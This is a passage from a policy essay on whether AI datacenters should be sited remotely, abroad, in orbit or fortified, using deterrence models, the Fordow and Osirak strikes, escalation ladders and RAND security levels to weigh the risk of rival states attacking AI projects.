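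Moving inland has also concentrated some of China's computing. The state newspaper China Daily says Inner Mongolia had about a seventh of the country's computing power in May 2026. The Horinger cluster, which includes the main datacenter parks of Hohhot and Ulanqab, accounted for 92 percent of the region's total. A few dozen buildings in open country could be a tempting target.

Neither country seems to have chosen these places mainly to protect people from attack. Developers look for power, land and officials who will grant permits. Brookings reports that some American counties have suspended datacenter construction, and several states are considering it, because residents object to how much electricity and water the sites use. A developer building a site for superintelligence would have the same needs, so a rival can learn little about an owner's intentions from a rural location.

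Brookings also notes that sites near users can answer their questions faster, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. If companies put their training sites in rural areas and keep more of their other work near cities, a rival would have a better idea of where to look for a dangerous project, though it could still guess wrong.

### Building abroad

American companies can also escape local objections and slow power connections by building abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and quick permits, and their government investment funds have bought stakes in AI infrastructure. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, wants the US government to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It also says the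 United States is still among the fastest countries at connecting new sites to power, so companies may have less need to go abroad than they claim.

A campus in the Emirati desert can be far from houses and still be within range of Iranian drones. Its location could also weaken deterrence, because a rival might expect Washington to retaliate less severely for an attack on an American company's property in a third country than for one on American soil, such as rural Texas. The host country would suffer most of the casualties, but it may lack the means to respond. Overseas siting could therefore make an attack on an American AI project less risky for a great power, even if the site is near a city.

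A rival could also pressure the host government. Brookings warns that local law may let a government demand data or change how a site operates, and that a country with a large share of American computing could use it as leverage in a dispute. A host that feared being bombed might switch off the datacenter to stay out of a war. That would stop the project with much less violence than a missile strike, but the United States would have given another government a say in whether its project continued.

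Brookings compares the danger with American dependence on chips from Taiwan, which it considers a more extreme case. If the sites abroad became important enough, the United States might have to promise to defend them, which could draw it into a local war. The problem extends beyond the United States. Two of the foreign sites that Epoch AI lists are around Johor Bahru, a large Malaysian city opposite Singapore. They belong to DayOne, which began as the international arm of a Chinese datacenter company.

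### Datacenters in orbit

Datacenters could also be placed in orbit, far from any city. SpaceX wants to do this to avoid the disputes over land, power and permits that delay datacenters on the ground. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates satellite communications in the United States, approved the company's request to launch up to a million computing satellites, a project it calls Starmind, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Astronomers and the Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, have raised concerns about collisions, pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and interference with telescopes.

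New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would carry a rack of chips and produce up to 250 kilowatts from its solar panels. The satellites would orbit about 500 to 1,000 kilometers up and send their results to Earth through SpaceX's Starlink network. Even if all that power went to the chips, matching New Carlisle would take more than 4,000 satellites. A million could supply 250 gigawatts, sixteen times the capacity of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The license gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch the first satellite.

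Attacking such a satellite network would kill nobody directly, and losing a few satellites would hardly slow it. But destroying thousands of them would fill low orbit with debris, which would also threaten the attacker's own satellites. China's 2007 anti-satellite missile test destroyed one satellite and left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. An attacker would probably prefer to jam the network's links or hack its control system. The worst option would be a nuclear explosion in space, which could disable many countries' satellites at once.

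Computing in orbit would also be hard to separate from other infrastructure. Armed forces use Starlink for communications, so an attack on it to stop an AI project could look like the start of a war. For now, SpaceX's plans for computing in orbit matter little to the balance between the United States and China. If SpaceX carries them out, a project in orbit would be difficult to attack, as dispersed networks are, but an attack would cause fewer casualties. It is unclear which would matter more to a government considering an attack.

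### Open country and bunkers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can consistently favor remote sites and oppose burial because burial makes an attack on the chips less likely to succeed, while a remote site mainly reduces the harm to people nearby. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" and argue that sabotaging a bid for total power can be a proportionate act of self-defense. A government would find it easier to defend a strike as proportionate if it killed ten engineers than if it killed a thousand residents.

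Remote siting does little to speed up the race or make it more expensive. Rural land is usually cheaper, and the owner builds nothing that an attacker would need more weapons to overcome. Remote siting could speed up AI development a little by helping companies find power. Each government can still see the other's projects and interrupt them, so neither has to worry that it will soon lose its last chance to act. Sites abroad are less predictable, because the host country's air defenses or politics can change.

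Remote siting could, however, increase the temptation to strike first. In the earlier example of two nervous countries, where a surprise strike was worth 2 to the attacker, holding back was best as long as each put the chance of attack below 25 percent. If remote siting reduces the fear of a wider war and raises the value of a surprise strike to 2.5, that limit falls to about 14 percent. The owner of a remote site loses just as much when a missile hits it, so nothing offsets the greater temptation. Dispersal reduces the temptation, which is one reason to combine it with remote siting. Several modest sites far from cities would put few people at risk without giving an attacker a single easy target.

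To prevent mistaken attacks, the MAIM proposal asks governments to open their datacenters to inspection. Inspectors could show a rival that a campus was doing ordinary work, which in the example with 100 and 20 units would keep it safe even in open country. But companies are already moving to rural sites for cheap power, and the United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's datacenters. Until they do, remote siting will make an attack less harmful without making it easier to tell which sites a rival has reason to attack.

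## Can fortifying a site provoke the attack it is meant to stop?

A remote datacenter stays about as easy to attack as when it opened, but one that is being buried or ringed with missile batteries gets harder to attack every month. Rivals can watch this work and may attack early, while they still can. They may also turn to harsher methods once milder ones stop working, or take the work as evidence that the owner means harm.

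### Attacking now or waiting

Suppose a government suspects that a rival's AI project may become dangerous. It can attack now, or keep watching and attack only if the danger becomes clear. If it waits, it will probably never have to attack. But if the rival is fortifying the site, a later attack is less likely to work.

Let q be the chance that the project proves dangerous, L the loss if it does and nobody stops it, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. An attack has a chance p₁ of working today and p₂ of working later. A government that attacks now pays C for certain and still suffers L if the project is dangerous and the attack fails, so its average loss is

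C + q(1 − p₁)L

If it waits, it pays nothing when the project turns out to be harmless, and its average loss is

q(C + (1 − p₂)L)

Attacking now is therefore better when

(p₁ − p₂) × q × L > (1 − q) × C

The left side is the price of attacking later at worse odds. The right side is the saving from not attacking a harmless project.

If q is 20 percent, L is 100, C is 10 and p₁ is 80 percent, the expected loss from attacking now is 14. If fortification will lower the chance of success to 50 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 12, so the government waits. If it will lower the chance to 30 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 16, so the government attacks.

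Now suppose the owner finished the same fortifications last year, so an attack has a 30 percent chance of success both today and later. Attacking now costs 24 and waiting still costs 16, so the government waits. The left side of the formula is zero whenever the odds will not change, however strong the protection is. Fortifications can therefore give a government a reason to hurry only while they are unfinished.

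The result also depends on how dangerous the project already looks:

| Chance that the project is dangerous | The government attacks now if a later attack would work less than |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | Never attacks early |
| 20 percent | 40 percent of the time |
| 30 percent | 57 percent of the time |
| 50 percent | 70 percent of the time |

An owner who wants protection therefore runs the least risk of attack by building it early, while rivals still think the project is probably harmless, and the most by waiting until the project looks alarming. This counts against the view that restraint now keeps the peace. But building early still leaves rivals with a poorer chance of stopping the project if it proves dangerous.

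The harm a government would suffer from attacking, C, matters just as much. With q at 20 percent, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 20, so a government would never attack early if C were 16 or more. If C were 50, it would need to be more than 62 percent sure of the danger. A war between the United States and China could easily do that much harm relative to what either expects to lose, which is a good reason to doubt that a half-built bunker would provoke either of them by itself. Supporters of MAIM would answer that L means the state does not survive, so C is small by comparison.

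The formula also assumes that the government will see the danger in time to act. Abecassis, the MIRI analyst who doubts that sabotage can deter, thinks fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. If so, waiting is a poor choice even if nobody is fortifying a site. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, the process would take months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

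Hendrycks and colleagues note that a rival could sabotage an underground project during its long construction. They offer this as another reason why building underground won't protect a bid for dominance, but construction is also when the pressure to attack is greatest. The chips would still be in surface buildings while the tunnels were being dug, so an attacker could either hit the chips before they moved or wreck the tunnels before they held anything valuable.

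### A promise nobody can enforce

The owner could try to calm its rival by promising never to use the bunker for superintelligence. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such promises often fail. War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle two governments should always prefer a settlement that reflects what each could win by fighting. But if one country later becomes stronger, no authority can hold it to that settlement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

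A country in decline may then fight even if it expects no attack. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on from Kuwait to control Saudi oil, it could have set terms that Americans would have had to accept.

Fearon thinks motives like these have caused more wars than the fear of a surprise attack, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also doubts that two governments that both prefer peace would often go to war only because each feared the other would strike first. If he is right, the earlier example of two nervous countries matters less than the timing problem.

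Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how large a change in power has to be before bargaining fails. Suppose two countries divide something that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of it. The declining country has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 60 percent of 80, or 48 a year. If its chance will fall to 40 percent, its rival will be able to demand 48, leaving the declining country 52, so it keeps the peace. If its chance will fall to 30 percent, the rival will demand 56 and leave it 44. A declining country that cares enough about the future will fight now, even if the rival offers it everything for the first year. In Powell's terms, war comes when the shift in power is larger than what both sides together save by not fighting.

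A finished bunker can cause such a shift even if it adds no chips, because it takes away the rival's ability to stop the work inside. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a similar fear, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, explicitly draws the connection to Fearon. A country with a decisive lead could break any treaty, since nobody would be able to punish it. The essay's author thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain such a lead. Other countries might willingly let it go ahead if it could guarantee to share the benefits. An AI system that refused to help its own government dominate others could make that guarantee believable, but nobody knows how to prove to a foreign government that a system would refuse.

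Fearon adds that a rising country may gain by limiting its own strength, because doing so can avert an attack. In the 18th and 19th centuries, a power that won territory often let its rivals take some too. The owner of a buried datacenter could deliberately leave its cooling towers exposed for the same reason.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) dispute how often this problem leads to war when a state's growing power comes from military investment. They argue that a rival can threaten to attack as soon as it sees such an investment, and that if the investment is fully visible, this threat is enough to prevent it. War becomes possible when the investment is hidden. The investor may hope to finish before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on inconclusive evidence. A datacenter bunker falls between the two cases because satellites can detect the removal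 of millions of tonnes of rock but not what the chips will do.

### The mountain at Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the closest real test of this question. In September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it was building a second enrichment plant. Days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom and that their intelligence services had already found it. Its halls were under roughly 80 meters of rock and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

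Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, soon began to warn that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity," the point at which so much of its program would be deep underground that Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. This was the argument for attacking now, because p₂ was falling fast. American officials were in less of a hurry because the United States had a 13.6-tonne bomb for deep targets, while Israel had neither the bomb nor an aircraft that could carry it.

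Israel did not attack then. Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow by early 2012, and in a 2015 agreement it promised to stop enriching there for 15 years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year. Israel attacked in June 2025, more than a decade after Iran was expected to enter the zone of immunity. It bombed other nuclear sites and left Fordow's halls to American aircraft, which dropped twelve of the heavy bombs on them.

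So unfinished protection created pressure to attack, as the formula suggests, but not enough to cause an attack. Barak's window closed only for Israel, and Israeli leaders could hope that the United States would act later. When both countries finally attacked, a different opportunity probably mattered more. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense in October 2024, so an attack was unusually likely to succeed, and would become less so as Iran rebuilt. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, close to weapons grade, which made its program look more dangerous than in 2012.

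When a country fortifies a site, the rival with the weakest bombs is the first to lose the chance to destroy it and so has the most reason to attack early. As far as is publicly known, China has no bomber that could carry a bomb like the American one to the United States. China would therefore lose the ability to destroy a deep American datacenter long before the United States lost the ability to destroy a deep Chinese one, and China has no stronger ally that could attack later.

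The United States attacked Fordow despite its depth. Shortly afterwards, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that there were clear signs of impact but that nobody could judge the damage underground, according to Avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju* ("Atomic Energy Agency"). He also said that the underground halls at Natanz, the main enrichment site, had been badly damaged when Israeli attacks cut the electricity. Fordow had its own emergency power. Computer chips would survive sudden power loss better than spinning centrifuges do, so a datacenter with a wrecked power supply might recover much sooner than an enrichment plant.

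The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the 2025 war began, and most of it may have survived. A little over 200 kilograms was in tunnels at Isfahan, the only target that seems to have escaped serious damage. The IAEA had also tracked a convoy that left Fordow just before the war, apparently carrying a substantial amount of uranium.

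Iran's uranium is more like a trained model's weights than like the chips, because Iran could move it by truck. An attack on a datacenter that had already finished training might likewise destroy the expensive chips but miss the weights that rivals feared.

The attackers also lost sight of the program. In June 2025 Iran had announced another underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so this announcement can hardly have caused it. JNS's *IAEA unsure of status of Iran’s new underground enrichment site* reports that inspectors had traveled to Isfahan for a first visit but had to cancel it when the war started, so they couldn't tell whether the plant held machines or was an empty hall. A year later the IAEA told its members that it had no information on the uranium stockpile and could not carry out its inspections (Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to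 inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)). In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the new plant was, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

The United States and Israel began bombing again in February 2026. They gave Iran's nuclear program as one of their reasons, even though President Trump had said the previous year's strikes obliterated it. American intelligence agreed that it had been obliterated, and reported that the entrances to the bombed tunnels were buried and sealed with cement. Grossi accepted that the attacks had set the program back considerably but said "a lot has survived," including knowledge and industrial skill (CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*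 (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were enriched further.

### Iraq after Osirak

In 1981 Israel did attack early, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said it acted then because bombing the reactor once it held radioactive fuel could have spread fallout over the city. In the formula, C would have risen while the chance of success stayed the same. With the earlier numbers, this alone would justify attacking at once only if C rose from 10 to more than 50.

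Attacking a datacenter can also become more harmful to civilians over time, even if the site isn't fortified. A new site may serve only its builders, but two years later hospitals and banks may depend on it. A rival that wanted to avoid harming civilians would have a reason to attack before that happened.

The 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but historians who have studied the Iraqi side are much less impressed by the result. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists and used Iraqi records, finds that the program had been drifting before the raid, without a firm order to build a weapon. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have watched the reactor. After the raid, Saddam Hussein backed a secret effort to enrich uranium instead. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on it and later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to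 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists have disputed many of his claims. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a program far larger than foreign governments had suspected.

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when that war ended the program. Syria did not rebuild the secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. An early attack can delay a program by years, and sometimes that is enough to stop it. But the raid on Iraq seems to have turned an uncertain, visible danger into a more serious, hidden one. The formula leaves this out because it counts any attack that destroys its target as a success. Grossi fears something similar in Iran, where he said he could not rule out that the fighting would persuade some officials that they need a bomb.

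These cases involve attackers who had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Strong countries have behaved more cautiously toward one another. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government did so. From 1967 China spent 17 years building a plutonium plant inside a mountain near Chongqing, and never finished it. Nobody attacked the plant, although it is unclear how much other governments knew about it.

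### When milder methods stop working

Protection also affects which kind of attack a rival chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects. The table below lists each step with the protection that would obstruct it.

| Step | Examples | What would obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings | Staff vetting, secure devices |
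| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | Cyber security, checks on training |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on datacenters or power plants, deleting code | Isolated networks, a separate power supply |
| Physical attack | Strikes on datacenters or the power plants that serve them | Burial, air defense, dispersal |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many datacenters, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Little that a datacenter owner can build |

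They prefer the quieter methods because these cause less diplomatic trouble. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so developers may blame a spoiled run on bad luck. They say one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether that weakness will last. A well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and fix security flaws, and better surveillance could catch insiders, leaving only missiles to deter the project. They describe a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. The government might fire to keep its threat believable, at the risk of nuclear war. They add that few cyberattacks have done great damage, even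 in wars between countries with strong hackers, so the lower steps may be weaker than the MAIM proposal assumes even without better security.

A numerical example shows when protection pushes a rival toward missiles. Suppose the rival government thinks there is an even chance that a project will do it 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 50. Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of removing the danger but would bring the government 3 units of harm, so its expected net benefit is 27. Missiles have a 90 percent chance but would bring 30 units of harm, so their expected net benefit is 15.

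| The owner protects against | Value of sabotage | Value of missiles | The rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 15 | Sabotage |
| Hackers and insiders | 2 | 15 | Missiles |
| Missiles | 27 | −15 | Sabotage |
| Both | 2 | −15 | Minor sabotage |

The table assumes that cyber security reduces the chance of successful sabotage to 10 percent and that burial reduces the chance of a successful missile attack to 30 percent. Under these assumptions, the rival uses missiles only when the site is protected against hackers but its buildings are exposed. If the site is buried but its networks are open, the rival turns to milder methods. This is the opposite of the usual view, in which cyber security seems harmless and bunkers seem provocative. But the result holds only if the rival would already consider missiles worthwhile. If a missile attack cost more than 43, the rival would settle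 for the little that sabotage could still achieve.

A rival facing protection against both might also look for another target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists training data on the internet, electricity supplies and chip manufacturing. Spoiling public data would be mild, though it would harm every developer who used it. Attacking chip factories would be far more serious, since most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues' final step, threats against targets unrelated to AI, has no clear limit. The datacenter's owner can't protect those targets, and the people who work or live near them have nothing to do with the project.

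The mild methods can also run out through use, because each act of sabotage reveals a weakness that the owner then repairs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that the number of available methods would fall toward zero, making the standoff unstable in the long run. It recommends avoiding large jumps in severity between responses and giving both sides clear ways to de-escalate. By that standard, the jump from deleting a rival's code to bombing its datacenter is the weakest part of the escalation ladder.

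In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for German nuclear research, without killing anyone. The Germans repaired the damage within months and strengthened the guard. Allied planners judged another raid too difficult and sent more than a hundred American bombers in November. The bombs killed about 20 Norwegian civilians but left the heavy-water equipment in the basement largely intact. Better security had led to a deadlier and less effective attack. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so bombing carried little additional risk of escalation. In peacetime, the same guards might have prevented a second attack.

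Iran's experience is harder to interpret. The Stuxnet worm came to light in 2010. Killings of Iranian scientists and explosions at nuclear sites followed over the next decade, then bombing in 2025. Iran's enemies appear to have escalated as milder methods stopped working, but its nuclear program was also growing more alarming throughout, which would have justified harsher methods to them even if the worm had kept working.

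### What a bunker tells a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that fortification can confirm hostile intent. In Fearon's account of signals, an action reveals something about a government only if a government with other intentions would be less likely to take it. Words seldom meet this condition. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but German leaders largely ignored him because they expected bluster from Russia in any case. Iran has always said that its nuclear program is peaceful, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, it would say so even if the program were not.

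A bunker costs billions to dig, but it is evidence that its owner is bidding for dominance only if harmless owners are less likely to dig one. Suppose rivals start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that an owner is making such a bid, and that 80 percent of owners who are would bury their sites. If only 5 percent of harmless owners would do so, seeing a bunker would raise the rivals' estimate from 10 to 64 percent. If 40 percent of harmless owners would, the estimate would rise to only 18 percent. If 80 percent would, it would stay at 10 percent.

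These estimates affect when a government would attack. With L at 100, C at 10 and an 80 percent chance of success today, a government that puts the danger at 64 percent attacks now if a later attack would have less than a 74 percent chance of success. A government that puts the danger at 18 percent attacks now only if that later chance is below about 35 percent. The same construction could therefore provoke an attack in one country but not in another, depending on how common bunkers are in each.

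In 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja were writing, owners had few peaceful reasons to bury a frontier datacenter. The attacks of 2026 gave owners in some places such a reason. A tunnel in Fujairah or outside Moscow is now easily explained as protection against further attacks, and the Emirati and Russian governments have both considered such sites. An owner in Wisconsin would need another explanation. It could cite terrorism, military data or the prospect of a war over Taiwan, but each of these would justify a smaller bunker than a superintelligence project would need.

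Hendrycks and Khoja's claim applies only to a rival that hardens its project after it has refused transparency and talks, and after other governments have begun sabotaging it to show their displeasure. The refusal is suspicious, but the hardening is much less so, since almost any owner would improve its defenses after an attack. If 90 percent of harmless owners and 95 percent of those seeking dominance would harden their projects, seeing a project hardened would raise the chance that its owner seeks dominance only from 10 to 10.5 percent. A government that took the new defenses as proof of a bid for dominance would be reacting partly to its own sabotage.

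Even a refusal to allow inspection can have an innocent explanation. Companies have trade secrets, and a government may not want foreigners to learn where a site's entrances and cooling pipes are. Fearon describes a similar dilemma before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's army and might have compromised if they had known how good it was. But Japan could hardly explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

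Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that mere rumors of fortification could alarm a rival, and Debs and Monteiro's argument about inconclusive evidence supports them. But this is a weak argument against protection, because rumors would spread even if no one built any. An owner who announced the work, its purpose and its size at the start would lose little secrecy, since satellites would show the excavation anyway.

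Fordow suggests how much this might help. When President Obama called the plant inconsistent with a peaceful program in 2009, he cited its size and layout, not its depth. It was too small to fuel power stations but large enough to produce material for weapons, and Iran had kept it secret. Iran said it built underground because its enemies threatened to bomb its nuclear sites, which they eventually did. Both accounts fit the facts. When the 2025 war began, the IAEA had known about the plant for 16 years and still said it had no proof that Iran planned to build a bomb.

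## Could rival states agree to limit protection and still guard against thieves and terrorists?

Announcing a bunker in advance may calm a rival, but it gives the rival no say in how well the owner protects the site. Rival governments could agree to limit protection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile defenses in 1972. Any limit would have to allow protection against thieves and terrorists, because neither government wants them inside a datacenter.

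### Whether to want a limit

American officials who believe that rivals will sabotage a bid for AI dominance could try to preserve that situation or to escape it. Delaney lists what each choice might involve:

| To preserve MAIM | To race for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Build datacenters in remote places, away from critical infrastructure | Harden datacenters early and invest in training across many sites |
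| Do without the highest level of cyber security | Commit to severe retaliation for sabotage |
| Make China more worried about the risks of racing | Persuade China that the United States would not use a decisive lead to crush it |
| Prepare war plans for halting a rival's project | |

People who want to preserve MAIM hope for a long joint slowdown that gives researchers time to learn how to control superintelligent AI. Delaney would forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that each country can monitor the other's projects and stop one by hacking rather than with missiles. People who prefer the race do not want the United States to give in to threats, especially if that means China's government will control a large part of the future.

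Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe in time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who fears a nuclear winter above all would want to avoid provoking anybody.

Before that essay, Wildeford and Delaney sketched an alternative to MAIM that combines punishment with denial. The United States would harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack on them, and make it difficult for China to judge how advanced they were or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this plan risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on which projects would justify an attack. The plan would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American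 victory.

The threat of retaliation would make an attack on a half-built bunker less attractive, but secrecy would encourage one. A rival would have to guess at the project's progress, and it would have trouble believing an American promise not to abuse a lead that the United States was hiding.

A reader who defended MAIM in reply to that article suggested instead that states that valued their mutual vulnerability might agree to concentrate their compute, disclose its location and use, and not harden it. The reader also thought a country could impose part of this alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground datacenter that a rival began to build. Making such a threat is easier than negotiating, but it commits the country to attacking if the rival goes ahead.

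### Terrorist-proof security

Leaving a site open to a rival government may also leave it open to everyone else. Hendrycks's advice to build "terrorist-proof" rather than "superpower-proof" security assumes that an owner can stop at a point between the two. RAND (2024) offered a way to locate that point in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each would probably stop:

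| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, more than one proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded buildings, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
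| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, eight independent layers |

Delaney's advice amounts to stopping at SL4. That would keep out criminals and most foreign spies, but a rival government that believed its survival was at stake would presumably give sabotage top priority and might still get through. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

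An SL4 ceiling would still remove much of what MAIM relies on. SL3 covers disgruntled employees as well as terrorists, so an owner who guards properly against terrorists also vets and watches the insiders whom Hendrycks and colleagues expect to tamper with training data. The gap in capability between terrorists and superpowers may also shrink, because Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources more dangerous. If he is right, owners would have to keep adding security to stop the same criminals, who would eventually get in under a fixed ceiling.

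RAND's study covers only the theft of weights, and the harm from theft depends on the thief. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with the weights of such a model could run it without safeguards for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If China stole a model, it would narrow its gap with the United States, whereas a terrorist group would gain a tool that both countries want to keep from it. The first kind of theft can lead to the second, because a government that steals a model may guard it badly.

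An owner can't easily stop theft while leaving a datacenter open to sabotage, because a hacker who can copy the weights can often alter them too. The power lines and coolers outside are the main exception, so governments could agree to secure the computers against everyone and leave that equipment within reach of missiles. But in the earlier example, missiles were the rival's best choice only when an exposed building had strong cyber security.

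Equal limits on security would not expose both countries equally, either. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance. He adds that spying to check a rival's progress is hard to separate from spying to catch up. If the American government kept security low to reassure China, it would also be giving away its research.

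### Standards now in preparation

Official work in the United States is moving toward more protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI datacenters. Companies are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear all the harm a break-in does to the country. The study recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and works up to protection against the most capable governments. It adds that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, so a country that left it out to preserve MAIM could not quickly add it later.

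In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that writes technical standards, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats to AI computing systems and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI datacenters. Companies don't have to follow it, but earlier NIST publications ended up in government contracts. The draft covers access, computing and data storage, and leaves fences, buildings, power and cooling to a related project. It also warns that attackers could intercept traffic between datacenters that train a model together.

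The agenda of a workshop held that month, published by NIST (2026), includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on additional requirements for SL5. The SL5 work comes from a task force that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and national security officials. The task force wants SL5 to cover buildings, staff and suppliers as well as computers. One reason for such breadth, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, is that current datacenter standards seldom deal with the signals equipment gives off, which a skilled spy can read from nearby.

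Protection might come sooner to sites that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for them that uses data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. Governments could lock down the sites that serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, and negotiate limits only for the sites that train new models. This division would be difficult because owners can use the same chips to train models and to run them.

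The United States has been slower than China to decide who is responsible for a datacenter under attack. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that the presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure does not designate datacenters, so no federal agency would lead the response. New America, another think tank, says the memorandum does designate them. Datacenters are not among the 16 sectors it lists, but many belong to companies in two that are, information technology and communications. China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires datacenters to protect themselves against domestic and foreign cyber threats.

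None of this work is meant to leave datacenters vulnerable to a rival. To accept a limit on security, the American government would have to reverse a policy its agencies have begun to carry out.

### What the ABM Treaty allowed

Hendrycks and colleagues want "formal understandings" against fortifying datacenters and cite the ABM Treaty as a model. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Since both countries had well over a thousand long-range missiles, 200 interceptors could not stop a determined attack. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, where, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists'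 *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*, it had already completed four sites with 64 interceptors. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it opened its only site in 1975 and closed it within months.

Most of the other clauses aimed to close ways around these limits. Neither country could develop launchers that moved on land or were based at sea, in the air or in space. Neither could build launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded quickly. Both countries also promised not to give other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, and not to test them for that purpose.

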